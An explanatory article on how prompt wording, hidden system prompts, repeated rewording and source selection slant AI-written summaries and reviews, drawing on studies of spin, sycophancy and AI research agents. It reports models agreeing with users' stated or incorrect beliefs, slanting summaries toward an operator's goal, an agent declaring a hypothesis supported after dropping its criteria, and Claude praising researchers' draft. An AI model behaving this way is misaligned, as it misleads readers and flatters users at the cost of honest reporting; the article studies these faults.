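# Accurate but Slanted: How Prompts and Source Selection Bias AI-Written Summaries and Reviews

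## How can a summary be accurate and still biased?

A person or language model writing a summary has to leave out most of the source material, decide what to put first, and choose words for what remains. Those choices can lead readers to a conclusion that the sources don't support, even when every statement in the summary is true. Slant is the overall lean that results, measured against a stated standard of fair representation, whether or not anyone intended it.

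A review is a summary that also makes a judgement. A literature review sums up the research on a question, a digest of customer reviews condenses what buyers wrote about a product, and a peer review describes and assesses a manuscript for the editor who must accept or reject it. A slanted literature review can misstate what is known about a treatment, and a slanted digest can obscure a defect that a fifth of buyers complained about. A slanted peer review harms the manuscript's author.

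### How a model turns sources into a summary

An AI-written summary starts from a source set, the documents it is to cover, which a user may paste in or the product may find by search. Software combines these documents with the user's request and any standing instructions to form the prompt. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes how likely each possible next token is, adds one to the text, and repeats the calculation until the summary ends. Many current models first write out intermediate reasoning in the same way. Nothing in this procedure forces the model to count the evidence on each side. The summary's balance depends on the model's training and the contents of the prompt, so different documents or a differently worded request can change it.

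Part of the prompt usually comes from someone other than the user. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company running a product places ahead of the user's request. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt with an instruction to provide healthy recipes. A user who asks that model what to cook gets healthy recipes without having mentioned health. The model's developer can write one layer of such instructions, and the company that builds a product on the model can add another. Both layers take precedence over what the user types, and the user normally sees neither. Some providers also instruct the model to keep the instructions secret, and *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) describes concealment as the general practice. As a partial exception, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for the Claude apps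 on its *System prompts* page. That version encourages factual and objective discussion, but it applies only to some chats with web search turned off and may differ from the instructions behind a summary of search results.

### Faithfulness and fair representation

A summary is faithful if its sources support each of its sentences. Researchers commonly test this one sentence at a time. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators label every sentence of a summary against the source document. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a model the source and a single sentence, and tells it to pass the sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to fail it when in doubt. This test is strict, but the model isn't given the rest of the summary, so it cannot detect that a sentence about the other side is missing.

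Whether a summary is fair to its sources depends on the whole text. Roughly, it is fair if someone who reads only the summary comes away with about the same view as someone who carefully read all the sources. Researchers have proposed more exact standards. For example, *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023), which covers online reviews among other material, defines a fair summary as one that does not underrepresent the perspectives of any group.

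A summary can be accurate and still leave out important points. A case study in *LOOMSUM* (2026), a paper on summarising long documents that mix text and tables, describes machine summaries that made only statements supported by the source but omitted the four claims about foreign exchange that the reference summary emphasised. The paper calls this "grounded omission". Terminology is not settled, however. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) scores coverage separately from faithfulness, but its faithfulness scale also deducts marks for missing major arguments.

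A checklist is less likely to catch what a summary leaves out if it doesn't ask about omissions. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a revised checklist for summaries of conversations that added questions about misleading omissions, outdated versions reported as final, and jokes or hypotheticals taken literally. Among summaries labelled consistent, the share that passed the checklist fell from 78.4% to 54.9% after the revision. Either the new questions were too strict or the labels had overlooked these kinds of faults, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

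Slant of this sort arises in a few ways that often occur together:

- Omission leaves out a point whose absence changes what a reader would conclude. "The board approved the merger" is true, and misleading if the board reversed its vote a month later.
- Selective emphasis gives some true points more space, prominence or force than their place in the source set warrants. A digest of 200 reviews of a kettle might spend half its length on a leak that four buyers mentioned.
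- Framing presents the same facts in words or an order that favour one interpretation. "Nine in ten patients survived the operation" and "one in ten patients died" report the same result.

Framing is the hardest of these to identify. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) found that newer models frame news more often than human writers do. They compare two one-sentence summaries of a BBC article about basking sharks off Scotland. The human writer reported that, according to scientists, satellite tagging had given valuable insights into the sharks' behaviour. GPT-3 wrote that several sharks arriving in Scottish waters in the summers of 2012 to 2014 "were tagged". They class the GPT-3 sentence as framed, saying it presents tagging as a possible danger to the sharks. Another reader could just as easily class the human sentence as framed, because it calls the insights valuable.

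### One set of trials, two summaries

Suppose that ten trials of a dietary supplement exist. Six found no effect, three found a benefit and one found harm. Suppose also that the trials are alike in size and quality, so that there is no reason to trust one above another. Here is a favourable summary:

> Three separate trials found that people who took the supplement did better than people who did not. Trials that found a benefit outnumber trials that found harm by three to one. Of the ten trials to date, only one reported harm.

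And an unfavourable one:

> In one trial, people who took the supplement ended up worse off than people who did not. Seven of the ten trials to date found no benefit. Fewer than a third found any.

All six sentences are true, so checking them one by one would find no errors. But a reader of the favourable summary would probably think the supplement worth trying, while a reader of the unfavourable one would probably not buy it.

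| Result | Favourable summary | Unfavourable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Six trials: no effect | Absent | Merged with the harmful trial as "seven of the ten" |
| Three trials: benefit | Opening sentence, with no total beside it | Last sentence, as "fewer than a third" |
| One trial: harm | Last sentence, as "only one" of ten | Opening sentence, described in full |

The favourable summary is slanted mainly because it omits the largest group of trials. It also mentions the total of ten only when describing the harm, where it makes one trial look rare, and not when describing the benefit, where it would make three trials look few. The unfavourable summary accounts for all ten results, but is slanted by its grouping, order and wording. An editor who looked only for missing results would therefore catch the favourable summary and pass the unfavourable one.

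The unfavourable summary is closer to the evidence on whether the supplement works, because most of the trials found no effect. But it distorts the evidence on safety by opening with the one trial out of ten that found harm. A plain version would read: "Ten trials have tested the supplement. Six found no effect, three found a benefit and one found harm." This is shorter than either slanted summary, so lack of space doesn't justify the slant. Real trials differ in size and quality, so a simple count may not be fair, and the writer has to weigh them.

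Language models produce similar pairs when their instructions change. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 invented decisions, each with three facts in favour of a product or policy and three against. Every model summarised each case under a neutral system prompt and again under one that named an institution's goal, such as raising enrolment. The facts and their order in the prompt stayed the same. The summaries included 99.6% of the adverse facts under the neutral prompt and 98.5% under the goal prompt. But under the goal prompt, favourable facts came earlier to a statistically significant degree in 11 of the 12 configurations, and the wording shifted towards the goal in all 12.

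One pair of summaries concerns a family choosing a health insurance plan, and both cover all six facts. In the role of an enrolment specialist, the model described an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900" and the lack of ordinary cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". It also added a claim, unsupported by the supplied facts, that this restriction keeps premiums low. A faithfulness check should catch that claim but could miss the slanted wording. The neutral summary is slanted too, since it ends by calling the out-of-pocket limit high and the costs unpredictable, though nothing in the six facts compares the plan with any other. The experiment therefore measures how far a goal moves a summary, not how far either summary is from a fair one.

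### Slanted summaries by human authors

The theory behind these distinctions comes from research on news. In *Framing*, an article that drew together scattered uses of the term, Entman (1993) wrote that framing "essentially involves selection and salience". A writer frames a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. Writers can make a point more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to familiar symbols. Leaving a point out can affect the audience as much as including it.

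Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of people chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

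Entman argued that reporters can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not make a rival interpretation equally salient. The same applies to summaries. Adding "six trials found no effect" to the end of the favourable summary above would fix the omission but might barely change the overall impression. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

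Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995, and asked why their conclusions differed. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported in 1998 that 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, against 13% of the others. (The news item's "88 times more likely" makes sense only as a ratio of odds; the percentages differ about sevenfold.) Very few of the authors had reviewed the evidence systematically, and three quarters of the articles did not disclose who paid for them. The comparison does not show whether the industry-linked authors reached their conclusions by choosing different studies or by describing the same ones differently. A chapter published by the European Environment Agency, which expands an earlier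 article by Bero, describes the industry's wider tactics of funding and publishing research that supported its position and suppressing or criticising research that did not.

Medical researchers call slant in reports of clinical trials "spin." *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) defines it as reporting that, whatever the motive, plays up the benefit of a treatment or distracts from the fact that the trial's main result was not statistically significant. The study examined reports of 72 such trials and found spin in the conclusions of 58.3% of the abstracts, in which researchers summarized their own trials, and 50% of the full articles.

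Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, gathered 35 studies of spin. In one sample of 43 wound care trials, 32 articles reported at least one nonsignificant outcome in the main text, but only 12 abstracts did. The evidence on whether funding drives spin was inconclusive, unlike the evidence from the tobacco reviews. More recently, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) identified spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Optimistic wording, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging", appeared in 20 of the trials, and selective omission of an outcome in only three. Spin also influenced expert readers in an experiment described in The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. In it, 300 clinicians read cancer trial abstracts with or without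 spin, and those who read the versions with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial.

### What AI changes

Barnes and Bero wrote of "flooding the scientific literature" with reviews. This used to be difficult because every review needed an author who had time to write it and was willing to sign it. A language model can draft a comparable text in minutes for very little money, and a user who dislikes the draft can ask for another.

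The drafts also read well even when the evidence behind them is weak. In *Frame-Checking Generative AI’s Role in Transmitting News*, Voitl and Roth (2026) argue that the polished, authoritative tone of AI search summaries hides how unreliable they can be, and that users largely cannot see the framing. Their paper is a commentary and does not measure the effect, but the worry is reasonable. Hesitant or clumsy writing can warn a reader that the writer had little evidence, whereas a model can write smoothly about one trial or ten.

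A system prompt goes into every conversation on a product, so one badly chosen line in it can slant a very large number of summaries. AI summaries also have many readers. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 30% said they do not and 10% were unsure. Among adults under 30, the share who read them was 72%, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). The question was whether people ever read these summaries, so the figures don't show how often they do or how many go on to open the sources.

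## How does the wording of a prompt steer a summary?

Suppose that a secondary school starts an hour later for one term and then publishes an evaluation with six findings. Pupils slept 25 minutes longer on average, late arrivals fell by a third, and two thirds of teachers found their classes more alert. But after-school clubs lost a quarter of their members, four in ten parents struggled to fit the new hours around work, and bus costs rose by £12,000. A user who pastes the evaluation into a chatbot and types "Summarise this" will probably get all six findings in roughly that order. A few extra words can produce a rather different summary of the same document, as these invented examples illustrate:

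| What changes | Before | After | Likely effect on the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | "Summarise this." | "You are the school's transport manager. Summarise this." | Opens with the bus costs |
| Audience | "Summarise this." | "Summarise this for parents." | Opens with the clash with working hours and may skip the teachers' views |
| Presupposition | "How did the later start go?" | "Why did the later start go so well?" | Explains the gains in sleep and punctuality, with drawbacks at the end as exceptions |
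| Points to stress | "Summarise the findings." | "Summarise the findings, especially on wellbeing." | Gives sleep and alertness most of the space, and costs a clause |
| Length | "Use one paragraph." | "Use one sentence." | Keeps two or three findings and loses the rest |
| Tone | "Use a plain tone." | "Use an upbeat tone." | "Slept 25 minutes longer" becomes "gained 25 precious minutes of sleep" |
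| Relevance | "Cover the main results." | "Cover only the results for pupils." | Parents and buses disappear |

Assigning the model a role mostly affects which facts it selects and the order it puts them in. Models learn from text that people wrote, and a transport manager's memo usually starts with transport, so a model given that role puts buses first even if the user never said that buses matter more than sleep. Naming an audience has a similar effect, except that the model has to infer what those readers need. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), a paper on meeting summaries, reports that models often get this wrong. It proposes having the model answer a questionnaire about the reader's expertise, interests and responsibilities before selecting facts.

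A presupposition in a prompt changes the task. "How did it go?" calls for an assessment, while "Why did it go so well?" calls for an explanation of a success, to which the lost club members are irrelevant. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use "construal" for the kind of problem a model treats its input as posing, and "salience" for how central each piece of information becomes to the answer. In one experiment, they gave three small models a claim and a fixed list of candidate evidence, and varied only the instruction, for example by emphasising support or refutation. This changed how the models used the evidence. These models are far smaller than those in commercial products, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is in everyday use.

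Telling the model what to stress changes how much space each finding gets, usually without omitting any. A rule about what counts as relevant is more drastic because it removes whole findings, yet it can look like routine editing. In the previous section's example of ten supplement trials, a rule to "report only statistically significant results" would delete the six trials that found no effect, leaving three that found a benefit and one that found harm. Instructions about tone should affect only the wording, but a model told to sound harsh may also reach harsher conclusions.

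### Why short summaries lose one side

A length limit can amplify a preference the model already has, even though the limit itself favours no conclusion. Suppose the model ranked the school's findings by importance, and a passing mention of wellbeing in the prompt lifted the three benefits slightly above the three drawbacks. (Real models don't explicitly compute such a ranking, but they do have to start with something and stop somewhere.) A summary with room for six findings would put the benefits first but still include the drawbacks, while the same mild preference would remove every drawback from a summary with room for three.

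The goal prompts that Giannouris and colleagues tested changed the order of the facts but kept nearly all of them, in summaries that had only six facts to cover. If each summary had stopped after its third fact, the prompts would presumably also have changed which facts appeared.

When the source set is large, even a long summary lacks room for everything. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 300 opinions on each of several topics and used software to pick out minority opinions by how unusual they were. Every model represented these opinions less well than the others. The gap was 34.4 times the gap between randomly chosen groups, but randomly chosen groups should barely differ, so the ratio is a poor guide to the absolute size of the loss. Lack of space could explain the result, but so could a tendency to follow the majority however much room the model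 has.

### Why models follow the user's view

The question "Why did the later start go so well?" also reveals the user's opinion to the model. Chat models tend to go along with such opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) credits early work by Perez and colleagues with finding that sycophancy can get worse as models get larger.

The usual explanation is that companies train chat models using people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and people may prefer the answer that agrees with them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that the user both supplies the claim and is the audience whose approval the model is trained to get.

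*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. Parikh tested open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, telling the model that the user had settled on an option raised its agreement with that option by 19 points before training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and by 42 points afterward.

Parikh's main experiment covered 106 models and 20 everyday yes-or-no decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy. Stating a settled choice ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement in 105 of the models, and by 24 points on average. When the question ended with "right?", older models tended to agree slightly more than with a neutral question, while many newer ones agreed less. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" but 48 points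 more often when the user announced a settled choice. Across all the models, a hesitant "maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than "right?". A model that appears to resist leading questions may therefore be resisting only one familiar form of them. However, agreeing with someone's choice of cat name is harmless, and these questions came with no documents that could contradict the user.

A user's stated opinion can sway a model even on questions that have a right answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that when users stated incorrect beliefs, models agreed with them 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed any one model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points.

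Source documents should offer some protection. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that when a supposedly reliable source in the prompt contradicts the user, models side with the source more often. But three of the six findings support the view that the later start was a success, so a model can please a user who holds that view without contradicting the evaluation.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how a question's wording affects the answer when the source documents stay the same. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered paired questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", in about 150 words each from the same clinical trial abstracts. Another model then judged what conclusion each answer said the evidence supported. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time,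 while answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time. In four-turn conversations where the simulated patient grew steadily more committed, the figures were 78.4% and 70.7%.

Rewording a single question therefore has a fairly small effect. It added about four points of disagreement to the 24 that Yun and colleagues found when they changed nothing. Their measure also records only whether the answers differ, not whether each one leaned the way its question did. The larger gap in conversations is more worrying for summaries, because many users refine a draft over several turns and reveal more of their view each time.

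### What explicit instructions do

An explicit instruction to look for one side can have a much larger effect. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of statistical results and one of four instructions: describe the results neutrally, assess them with complete honesty, build the strongest case for their importance, or look exclusively for weaknesses. None of the instructions told the model to write anything false.

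They used four sets of results: a real effect, an apparent effect explained by a confound (another factor), a large study that found nothing, and a study too small to be conclusive. They generated 30 reports for each combination, and a second model compared each report with the correct interpretation. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of reports with a wrong conclusion and the second is the percentage with a slanted tone.

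| Results supplied | Neutral | Honest | Find strengths | Find weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Confounded effect | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| No effect, large study | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| Unclear, small study | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

When the instruction was to find weaknesses, 29 of 30 reports cast doubt on a real effect. They did so without inventing numbers, by citing the sample size or treating the consistency of the results as suspicious. When the instruction was to find strengths, all 30 reports on the small study reached a wrong conclusion. Most were overconfident rather than flattering, since they did not claim the benefit the user wanted but called the result a credible finding of no effect, when the study was too small to tell.

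Balani and Panda write that two of the sixteen combinations account for nearly all the wrong conclusions, but their figures imply that these two produced 59 of the 88 and that the search for weaknesses in the small study produced another 21. The tone scores are hard to interpret because the judge was told to mark a shift in tone only when a report's conclusion was still correct, yet it often marked the same report for both a shift in tone and a wrong conclusion. Even so, tone shifted in many cases where the conclusion did not, so a reader who checked only the conclusion would have missed most of the slant. The confounded results were the hardest to misreport, perhaps because they included a failed check that left little room for dispute.

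Other experiments have used AI agents that analyse a dataset themselves and then report their findings. The data stay fixed, but the agent decides which calculations to run, so a prompt can steer both the analysis and the report. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated these two effects. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When they told Claude Code to seek results that supported this hypothesis, the share of its reports declaring the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates barely changed, but it had dropped the rule for deciding what pattern of estimates would count as support. This comes close to slanted summarising, because the prompt mainly changed how the agent interpreted its estimates.

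Researchers disagree about whether stating a belief in a prompt is enough to change AI agents' results without an instruction to act on it. Alizadeh and colleagues found that giving agents an anti-immigration view in the prompt changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses and found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told that it was implausible. The difference between the most sceptical agents and those encouraged to look for support was larger, at 34 to 66 points depending on the dataset.

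By contrast, in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) changed AI agents' findings by giving them a belief in one short paragraph and telling them to analyse the data rigorously. On the immigration question, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Another AI system checked 160 analyses across four questions for major errors in method, and 137 passed.

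A difference in study design may explain the conflict. Each agent in the study by Miao and colleagues fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then reported one of them. The opposing agents got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them widened as they chose what to try next, and again when they picked a result to report. In one case, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent saw essentially the same negative estimate. The first took it as support, while the second attributed it to differences between countries and kept looking. If this explanation is right, a mild belief matters most when the model has a lot of material and can report little of it, as in a short summary of many documents.

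### Prompt-hacking

A user who dislikes a draft can keep rewording the request until a draft supports the conclusion they wanted. In *Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion paper without an experiment, Kosch and Feger (2025) warn that researchers may do this, deliberately or without quite noticing, when they use models to analyse data. They also propose the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". Ordinary prompt engineering involves the same rewording, but it becomes prompt-hacking when the user chooses a draft because it supports the conclusion they wanted and doesn't disclose the others.

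The name comes from p-hacking in statistics. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when no effect exists. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist therefore has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result, and can publish only that result.

The same arithmetic applies to drafts. Suppose that a neutral prompt gives a favourable draft with probability *p*. A single draft is then not favourable with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent drafts all fail to be favourable with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one favourable draft is

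1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.2, three tries give a 49% chance, five give 67% and ten give 89%. If *p* is 0.05, ten tries give 40%.

In practice, *p* will vary with the sources and the model. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited the summary features of three web browsers and found that 94.7% of politically neutral news articles received neutral summaries. If the remaining 5.3% leaned left and right equally often, *p* for a given direction would be about 0.026, and at least one of ten tries would succeed 23% of the time. But this rate is across different articles, so it doesn't show how often repeated summaries of one article would differ.

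Drafts from the same model and sources resemble one another, so they violate the formula's assumption of independence. Suppose that half of all source sets yield a favourable draft 40% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 20%, but the chance of getting at least one favourable draft in ten tries falls from 89% to about 50%, because rerunning doesn't help with the half that never yield one.

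The formula can also understate the problem, because people don't reword at random. They read the failed draft and adjust the prompt to fix what displeased them, so *p* rises with each try. A user willing to ask openly for one side would normally need only one draft. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the instruction to find weaknesses in a real effect worked 29 times out of 30.

Kosch and Feger also argue that statistical methods are neutral tools that people misuse, whereas language models have biases of their own, and that the variability of the models' output makes misuse harder to uncover. The claim about variability seems too pessimistic when the prompt and sources are public, because anyone could then run a neutral prompt a hundred times and see how unusual the reported draft is. Miao and colleagues propose a similar measure for data analysis, the m-value, which is the probability that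 another reasonable analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.

In text annotation, where a model labels thousands of texts and a researcher runs statistics on the labels, trying different models and prompts can produce false findings. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 such tasks with 18 models and several paraphrases of each prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. They call wrong conclusions that arise from the choice of model or prompt "LLM hacking", and place it earlier than p-hacking because it alters the data rather than the analysis.

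They also found that the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation they could account for in the risk of a wrong conclusion. This is compatible with the 94.4% figure because switching from one reasonable prompt to another may do little on average, but someone searching for a particular result needs only one combination that works. Their search covered models as well as prompts, so the 94.4% doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone.

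A prompt or setting that produces a false result on one model may not do so on the next. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 11 prompts and settings on 20 models, using two labelling tasks where the true effect was zero. When one of the 11 produced a false effect on one model, in about 73% of cases it did not produce one on the next model released. Some of the 11 contained biasing instructions and others varied only technical settings, so the figure doesn't separate deliberate steering from luck.

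Earlier work showed that even tiny changes to a prompt can steer the answer. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024) replaced a few words with synonyms in requests for recommendations, such as which brand of a product to buy. This raised the probability that the answer mentioned a chosen target by up to 78.3 percentage points, and a variant of the method lowered it by up to 98.2 points. Participants in a user study could not tell the altered prompts from the originals.

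These are maximum effects, measured on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, which newer models have since overtaken. Lin and colleagues also chose among the candidate prompts by calculating which would promote the target most, and the models had no documents to summarise. The study showed that a prompt can look neutral even when it was chosen to promote a target, but it doesn't show how much a synonym would change a current model's summary of documents it has been given.

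### When a one-sided brief is legitimate

Many people have good reasons to want a one-sided summary. A barrister needs the case for the defence. An engineer fixing a kettle needs only the complaints, and an author may want every possible objection to a manuscript before a hostile reviewer sees it. A summary of "reported faults" that covers all the faults is fair within its scope, even if most buyers were happy. An argument for one side is not dishonest if readers can recognise it as an argument. A school governor might sensibly ask for the best case for a later school start and the best case against it, and read both.

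Such a text can mislead a reader who takes it for a balanced account. Whoever wrote the prompt knows what the model was told to leave out, but a colleague who receives the result by email does not. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the full prompts behind AI-generated analyses, as they would code and data. Publishing the prompt behind a summary would reveal an instruction to favour one side. It would not reveal prompt-hacking unless the author also disclosed the discarded drafts, because the prompt the author kept may look neutral.

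A label can justify selecting evidence, but not drawing a false conclusion. Balani and Panda told a model to look only for weaknesses in a real effect, so it was following instructions when it listed reasons for doubt. A reader who knew of the instruction could discount the list, but the conclusion that the effect was doubtful would still be wrong. Readers who see the label "one-sided summary" also learn that something is missing, but not what. A better label for the school's case might read: "The case for a later start. The same evaluation also found that clubs lost a quarter of their members, that four in ten parents struggled with the hours, and that buses cost £12,000 more."

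## How does the choice of sources decide the conclusion?

Suppose that a town is thinking of banning cars from its high street, and a council officer asks an AI search tool how such bans affect shops. Hundreds of documents bear on the question, and the tool will cite perhaps a dozen. Even if the officer words the request neutrally and the model summarises each document fairly, the answer depends on which dozen it used. Documents can drop out at five stages:

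1. The tool chooses its search terms. "Pedestrianisation" turns up studies by transport planners, while shopkeepers who object are more likely to write about parking and lost trade.
2. The tool can find only what its search engine covers and what websites let it open. A traders' survey may sit behind a paywall or on a site that blocks automated visitors.
3. The search engine ranks the results, and the tool may look only at the first ten or twenty.
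4. The model screens those results, often from titles and abstracts, and keeps the ones that look relevant. A report on bus timetables with a useful chapter on shop takings could fail here.
5. The model writes its answer from the documents it has kept, but it may skim some of them and never mention others.

Small preferences compound over these stages. Suppose 100 documents favour the ban and 100 oppose it, and each stage keeps 85% of the favourable ones and 75% of the others. After five stages, 44 favourable documents and 24 unfavourable ones remain. The even split has become nearly two to one, although someone who inspected any single stage would see little wrong.

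Documents lost before screening are the hardest to notice, because nobody has looked at them and rejected them. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) call this the "bias of ignorance". In a small test during the team's own review, Saadi Lahlou withheld a relevant theory from outside the mainstream from the co-authors to see whether their AI-assisted search would find it, and the search did not.

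### The same prompt with different papers

Lahlou and three co-authors, who already knew the subject well, were reviewing research on how food systems become more sustainable. They used several chatbots to help collect 280 papers. Two of the researchers rated every paper for relevance and quality, then agreed on the 31 they considered most relevant. Anthropic's model Claude rated the same papers, and only six of its top 31 were among the researchers' 31. Two random sets of 31 would share between three and four papers on average, so the overlap was little more than chance would predict.

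The researchers did not agree closely with each other either. Their separate ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The two comparisons between a researcher and a model had kappas of 0.17 and about zero. Another pair of experts might therefore have picked a noticeably different set of 31.

Claude then wrote a review of about 1,500 words from each set, using the same prompt, which didn't ask for a mainstream or a critical review. The review from Claude's own selection was mainstream and politically neutral, and built on the field's standard theory, the Multi-Level Perspective, in which new practices develop in sheltered niches and then change the wider system. The researchers' selection included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, and the review Claude wrote from it was critical and focused on power, inequality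 and the legacy of colonialism.

Either review would mislead a reader who saw only that one. In the mainstream review, Claude called for future research on power and the experiences of the Global South as if little existed, though the researchers' selection already contained a good deal of it. In the critical review, Claude listed objections to the Multi-Level Perspective without explaining the theory. Lahlou and colleagues suggest that the model gives ideas space according to how many papers discuss them, not how important they are. If so, any neutral prompt will produce this kind of review when many of the papers criticize a theory and few explain it.

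The researchers' selection is not a neutral standard, though. They valued originality, which favours papers that depart from the mainstream, and had built part of the pool by searching for work on political economy. They also dropped papers that looked irrelevant from the abstract and an AI-written summary, without reading further. The experiment shows that the selection changed the review, but not which selection represented the 280 papers more fairly.

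It also covers one topic and one team, and the comparison is qualitative. The researchers who chose one of the sets judged the results themselves, and they describe only one review from each set. Several reviews from each set would have been a stronger test, because models give varying answers even when nothing changes, as Yun and colleagues found when medical questions were repeated. But chance probably doesn't explain most of the contrast, because the colonial history in the critical review came from papers that the other set largely lacked.

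Further requests changed the critical review greatly, although the papers stayed the same. The researchers edited it into a longer version with their own arguments and asked Claude to compare the two. Claude praised their version as more sophisticated and politically aware, and listed improvements to both. When Lahlou asked it to make them, Claude wrote 8,847 words, including a suggestion that real change might require "land occupations, seed sovereignty movements, food riots". Later drafts added themes, such as gender, that the papers hardly covered.

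Lahlou asked Claude for a 1,500-word synthesis, found it more critical than the team's own position, and told Claude to tone it down. The final version was much milder, though not as bland as the mainstream review. It was closer to Lahlou's opinion, but not necessarily closer to the papers. Someone with no opinion on the subject would have had no reason to ask for the change.

Lahlou and colleagues attribute Claude's mainstream selection to its training, in which established ideas are the most common. The small overlap shows that Claude chose differently from the researchers, but not why. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) offers limited evidence that models generally favour whatever is most common. Four models picked the most relevant references for a paper from pools of 20 to 48. Each reference had invented author names, either all male or all female. Two Claude models chose references from whichever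 sex dominated the pool about 3% to 6% more often, while GPT-4o favoured men regardless of the pool. Telling GPT-4o and one of the Claude models not to do this made little difference. The effects are small, newer models have replaced all four, and the experiment varied names, not viewpoints. At most, it suggests that screening can add to an imbalance already in the pool.

### What search tools can reach

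Counting what a search missed requires a list of everything it should have found. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had such a list for the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had earlier led a review that identified 102 articles containing the phrase. In July and August 2026, the team used the same prompt to ask five AI tools to find these articles. Three were online assistants in their deep research modes, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, but can still give one-sided answers. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, were agents that run on the user's own computer and can use its browser. The team also reran both agents after logging in to a university library.

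| Tool | Articles found, of 102 | After library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web) | 7 | Not tested |

Together the five tools found 57 articles in the first search. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so nobody could check the rest. The ranking of the tools is unreliable because each ran only once and the conditions were not identical. The effect of the login is much larger than this uncertainty. With the login, Claude Code found five times as many articles using the same model and prompt.

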